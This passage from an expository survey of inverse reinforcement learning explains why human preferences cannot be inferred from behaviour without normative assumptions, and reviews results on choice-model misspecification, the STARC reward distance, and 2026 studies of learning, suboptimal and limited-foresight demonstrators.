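When many explanations fit the same facts, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. They argue that preferring short programs does not solve the problem:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward produces it. The program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
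2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code produce each degenerate pair. One of them, for example, needs only "reward 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else" and "take the option with the highest reward".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.

A similar argument applies if we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back. The behaviour stays the same, and the change adds very little code. So for every sensible account of what someone wants, there is an almost equally simple one in which the person wants the exact opposite and consistently acts against their own wants.

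Armstrong and Mindermann prove both results for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, such as taking a maximum or changing a sign. They do not formally define a reasonable language, and they concede that the results fail in a language designed to encode the true pair as a single "0".

An explanation that is "almost as simple" as another can also be much less probable. A preference for simplicity usually halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of program, so if reversing the signs takes 20 bits, the reversed account is about a million times less probable than the original. The proof limits the difference in length but doesn't make the two accounts equally likely.

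The argument depends more heavily on a further step, which Armstrong and Mindermann label a conjecture: that the sensible pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. If it takes thousands of extra bits, a preference for simplicity would practically exclude it. They give three reasons to believe this:

- A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine.
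- Judgments about what is rational differ between cultures, between people and even within one person, so the behaviour alone does not determine them.
- Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to derive people's aims from their behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

The second reason is the most relevant. A record of behaviour already contains the effects of every bias, and the question is how much has to be added to that record to separate those effects from preferences. Disagreement shows that something has to be added, but not how much.

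### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an algorithm needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake that can't be learned from any record of behaviour. They compare this to David Hume's argument that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. People must share such assumptions, since they constantly judge one another's motives and mistakes and often agree. Softmax choice is also a normative assumption. The two groups in the intensive-care studies made opposite normative assumptions about unusual decisions, with one treating them as responses to missing information and the other as errors.

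The assumptions may not have to be strong. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal ones, together with enough data, will determine the rest. They mention an algorithm that starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a person's systematic errors. Rohin Shah and colleagues later tried to learn biases from behaviour in many similar tasks and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, as Hong, Bhatia and Dragan note in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022).

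What people say about themselves is also evidence. The office worker might say, "I wish I took the stairs." This is only more behaviour, and someone who always does the opposite of what they want might also say the opposite of what they mean. But anyone willing to assume that people usually mean what they say can dismiss that account. This assumption is much weaker than softmax choice, although the clinical studies showed that it can't be trusted for exact weights.

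Researchers could also treat biases as sensible shortcuts for a brain with limited time and memory, which would make some planners more plausible than others. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this would work in practice. They add that deriving the shortcuts from our evolutionary past would require human goals to roughly match what evolution selects for, which they do not.

### Which wrong choice models do no harm

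An algorithm more often has a reasonable but somewhat wrong model of how people choose than no model at all. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which of these errors matter. In their framework, a person with a true reward chooses in one way, and the algorithm assumes another. With unlimited data, the algorithm finds a reward that would produce the observed behaviour if its assumption were right. They call the assumed model robust to the error if this reward is always equivalent to the true one. Two rewards can count as equivalent if they have the same best policies or, more strictly, if they rank all policies in the same order.

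| Assumed choice model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect choice | None | None; the ranking may be wrong even without an error |
| Softmax over optimal action values | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions have the highest | A wrong value of β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on randomness |

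For example, suppose a diner likes soup best, then salad, then chips, but chooses soup 60% of the time, chips 30% and salad 10%, because the chips are next to the till. An algorithm that assumes softmax choice will infer correctly that soup is best, but wrongly that the diner prefers chips to salad. The error matters only when soup is unavailable, because the algorithm would then choose chips for the diner instead of salad.

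In all three models, a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities can lead to a learned reward that doesn't have exactly the same best policies as the true one. Skalse and Abate found the result for the discount factor surprising, because researchers often choose that number rather arbitrarily. They expected a nearly correct value to give at least a similar ranking of policies. To check this, they needed a way to measure how far apart two rewards are.

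### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Subtracting one list of rewards from another doesn't measure how differently they rank behaviour. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, short for standardised reward comparison, first remove the differences that have no effect on the ranking of policies. One version has three steps:

1. Choose any reference policy. Replace the reward of each action by its advantage: the value of taking that action once and then following the reference policy, minus the value of following the reference policy from the start. This removes potential-based shaping and any redistribution of reward among an action's possible outcomes.
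2. Divide the resulting list of numbers by its length as a vector, which removes differences of scale.
3. Take half the ordinary distance between the two lists. A result of 0 means that the rewards rank all policies alike, and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders.

The walker from the valley and the summit shows the effect. Suppose the reference policy is to stay put everywhere, and γ = 0.9. Climbing then has an advantage of 9 and descending has an advantage of −10, both under the original reward and under the shaped reward that made the walker seem to hate the climb. The next table compares the original reward with four others.

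| Compared with the original reward | Distance between the raw numbers | Standardised distance |
|---|---|---|
| The shaped reward | 13.5 | 0 |
| The original multiplied by 100 | 99 | 0 |
| −1 for staying on the summit | 2 | 1 |
| 1 for staying in either place | 1 | 0.69 |

The reward for the walker who hates the summit is numerically closer to the original than either of the two rewards that lead to the same ranking. Comparing raw weights can mislead in the same way. In the intensive-care study, shaping could double the weight for taking a patient off the ventilator without changing the best treatment.

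Skalse and colleagues prove that their distance bounds regret from above and below. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The true reward lost, as a share of the gap between the best and worst policies, is at most a constant times the distance. For some pair of policies, this loss is at least another constant times the distance. Any other measure with both properties must agree with theirs up to constant factors. The constants depend on the environment, so a distance of 0.1 can mean a larger loss in one environment than in another.

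In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a standardised distance correlated with regret at 0.856. Two earlier measures, EPIC and DARD, reached 0.778 and 0.782. The distance is harder to estimate in a continuous environment, which requires sampling. In a simulation of a robot arm reaching for a target, the estimated distance between two equivalent rewards was 0.90 instead of 0, on a scale where the opposite reward scored 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly, but the size of a single estimate would have been misleading.

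### Small errors with large effects

Skalse and Abate (2024) used this distance to revisit the discount factor in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They prove that if the assumed value is even slightly wrong, all three standard models can return a reward at a distance of nearly 0.5 or more from the true one. The only exception is an environment where actions make no difference to what happens next.

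For example, suppose the walker has a discount factor of 0.9 and likes only being on the summit, but the analyst assumes a discount factor of 0.898. Under that assumption, the rewards in both right-hand columns reproduce the walker's softmax choices, apart from rounding.

| Step | True reward | Inferred, with two rewards fixed at 0 | Inferred, without restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the valley | 0 | 0 | 0 |
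| Climb to the summit | 0 | 0.002 | 898 |
| Stay on the summit | 1 | 1.002 | −101 |
| Descend to the valley | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

If the analyst fixes the rewards for staying in the valley and descending at 0, the error in the discount factor hardly matters. In the last column, however, staying on the summit is unpleasant, but leaving carries such a large penalty that staying is slightly better at a discount factor of 0.898. At the true value of 0.9, future unpleasantness counts for slightly more, and the best plan is to leave at once and never return.

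Wrong transition probabilities cause the same kind of error. An analyst who believes a coin is fair can't distinguish a sure reward of ½ from a bet worth 1,000 on heads and −999 on tails. If the coin lands heads 49% of the time, the bet's expected value is about −19.5.

Skalse and Abate also prove that a choice model is never robust to small changes in the observed policy if behaviour varies continuously with the reward, as it does in softmax. For example, if an almost indifferent editor picks the clearer manuscript 50.1% of the time and the analyst records 49.9%, the inferred weight on clarity has the wrong sign, and the inferred reward is as far as possible from the true one. For the editor who picks the clearer manuscript 73% of the time, recording 72% lowers the weight only from 0.99 to 0.94. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all rewards at once, but errors can still be small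 for an expert with definite preferences.

These proofs show that bad rewards can fit the data, but not how often an algorithm would return one. For example, an algorithm biased toward small numbers would never return the reward in the last column of the table. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards may avoid some of the negative results, as long as the true reward is still among them.

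### When a better model of people gives a better reward

Hong and colleagues reach a more hopeful conclusion, though they also begin with a bad case. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person whose choices differ from the assumed model by as little as one likes in every state, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. The construction greatly raises the probability of the exact actions recorded, but not of nearby actions. A driver, for example, would have to favour a steering angle of 3.172 degrees over 3.171 for no reason. They consider such behaviour unlikely in practice.

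They then prove a limit on the error under two conditions. The data must single out one reward, and the logarithm of each action's probability must be strongly concave in the reward's parameters θ. Roughly, this means that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Then

average of ‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2 / c) × D,

where θ̃ is the inferred reward, θ* is the true one, and c measures how strong the concavity is. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the assumed ones, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Because the error is squared, reducing D to a quarter halves the limit on the error itself.

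Hong and colleagues also derive a limit on D for a wrong discount factor, but it can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.898, the limit is about 0.78, which is larger than the divergence from predicting the walker's choices by tossing a coin.

In their experiments, the reward error grew gradually with D. They simulated people who were short-sighted, underestimated randomness or were still learning a task. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player has to land a spacecraft on a pad. Many crashed before they moved far enough sideways, because they failed to allow for gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed choice model step by step from near-perfect play towards a model of how these people actually played, the estimate of the players' goal improved steadily.

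These tests could hardly have produced severe errors, because each had only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad. With only one unknown, shaping can't hide a completely different reward. Skalse and Abate similarly criticise the theory for assuming a unique best-fitting reward, which is rare in practice, and for measuring error in raw parameters. They also object that Hong and colleagues don't establish whether the concavity condition usually holds. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task in which it doesn't. The two sets of results are still compatible, because better models of people do lead to better rewards if the researcher has already narrowed the possible rewards to a small set that includes the true one.

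Not knowing how an expert is irrational may be more of a problem than the irrationality itself. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan simulated people with various biases. When the algorithm knew which bias a person had, its inference was better for some biases than for others, but these differences were far smaller than the harm from assuming softmax choice regardless of the bias. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far away to notice. An algorithm that assumes softmax choice concludes that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one.

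### Experts who are still learning

Three studies from 2026 replace the assumption of a fixed, nearly optimal expert with more realistic assumptions. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (May 2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues consider a person who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film, and analyse two assumptions about how that person learns.

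One is that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can then learn which action is best by predicting that the person will repeat their last choice. If rewards are between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the person's. With several states, the extra loss is at most the number of states. But, as with the editor who never errs, the choices don't show how much the person values the other actions.

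The other assumption is that the person makes softmax choices using reward estimates that approach the true values. The observer can then count how often the person takes each action and solve the softmax formula for the rewards. Early choices distort the counts, but their effect shrinks as more choices are counted. Suppose a viewer picks at random between a thriller and a comedy for the first 100 evenings and afterwards picks the thriller 73% of the time. The estimated difference in value is 0.88 after 1,000 evenings and 0.98 after 10,000, close to the true 0.99.

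Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error shrinks in this way, but their limit on the error becomes very large if there is an action the person hardly ever takes. The observer must also know how consistent the person is and assume a value for the average reward, since choices reveal neither. The guarantee depends on the person continuing to make informative mistakes, so it would not apply to someone who eventually stopped.

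### Several experts, none of them optimal

Also in May, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, replaced the choice model with the assumption that the researcher knows an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible policy. They keep every reward function consistent with all of these limits, so adding a demonstrator can shrink this set but not enlarge it.

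Suppose someone takes the lift 70% of the time and the stairs 30%, and the two rewards are positive and add up to 1. If ε is 0, both options must be equally good, so each has a reward of 0.5. If ε is 0.1, the reward for the lift can be anywhere between 0.43 and 0.67, and if ε is 0.3, anywhere between 0.29 and 1. The result depends heavily on ε, which can't be inferred from behaviour because how badly someone is doing depends on what they want. The choice of ε is therefore a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. If ε is too small, the method excludes the true reward.

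Kim and colleagues prove that the remaining rewards can come arbitrarily close to making the truly best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is near that policy. This requires the demonstrators' weaknesses to differ enough for their limits to rule out the wrong rewards. In a test on a grid with 20 shortcuts, each simulated demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The table shows how far the truly best policy fell short of optimal under the learned reward, so lower is better.

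| Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on suboptimality | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy hardly improved because it rewards what demonstrators do most often, and at any given shortcut 19 of the 20 went the long way round. In a second test, a small language model learned from five demonstrators who could each use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model rated the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, up from 64% with a single demonstrator. The maximum-entropy version averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

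A constant reward still fits, so the researchers pick the reward that puts the demonstrators furthest ahead of a policy they assume is bad. When the limits are unknown, they suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while monitoring performance. They consider finding a more principled method an open problem.

### Foresight that varies with the situation

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, November 2026) assumes that people have one reward function but plan only a limited number of steps ahead, a number that depends on the situation. It builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, in which one network learns a reward by learning to distinguish people's actions from a program's, while the program learns to act more like the people. The paper's method trains several policies on the same reward,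 each with a different planning depth. Another network then estimates how much weight to give each depth in each state.

The researchers tested the method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway. The percentages show how often each model's most probable action matched the person's in held-out episodes.

| Model | Crossing | Overtaking |
|---|---|---|
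| Standard adversarial method | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Several depths, with weights fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Several depths, with weights varying by state | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Direct imitation, with no reward | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Letting the weights vary by state improved on fixed weights by three to four percentage points, which is some evidence that foresight changes from moment to moment. Direct imitation still predicted best, though on the motorway a rule of thumb based on time to collision did equally well.

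The new planning assumption improved the predictions without changing the reward much. The rewards from the new and standard methods correlated at about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for overtaking, not far from the correlations between repeated runs of the same method. But these correlations compare raw rewards, so they don't show how similarly the two methods would rank policies.

The inferred depths were also related to some of people's questionnaire answers. People whose depth varied more when crossing the road reported less anxiety (a correlation of −0.295, p = 0.033), but this was no longer significant after controlling for task performance. More impulsive people planned further ahead near other cars on the motorway, relative to their planning elsewhere (0.423 with the same control, p = 0.003), while the correlation near cars at the crossing was negative and not significant (−0.245, p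 = 0.080). Kim and colleagues explain the opposite signs by saying that impulsive people shift their depth in the same direction as everyone else in each task, but by a larger amount. However, the motorway measure was only weakly reproducible when they retrained the model.

They propose a more direct test, putting the same person under time pressure. If the method separates planning from preferences, the inferred planning depth should fall while the inferred reward stays the same. This test still needs the normative assumption that hurrying people changes how far ahead they plan but not what they want.
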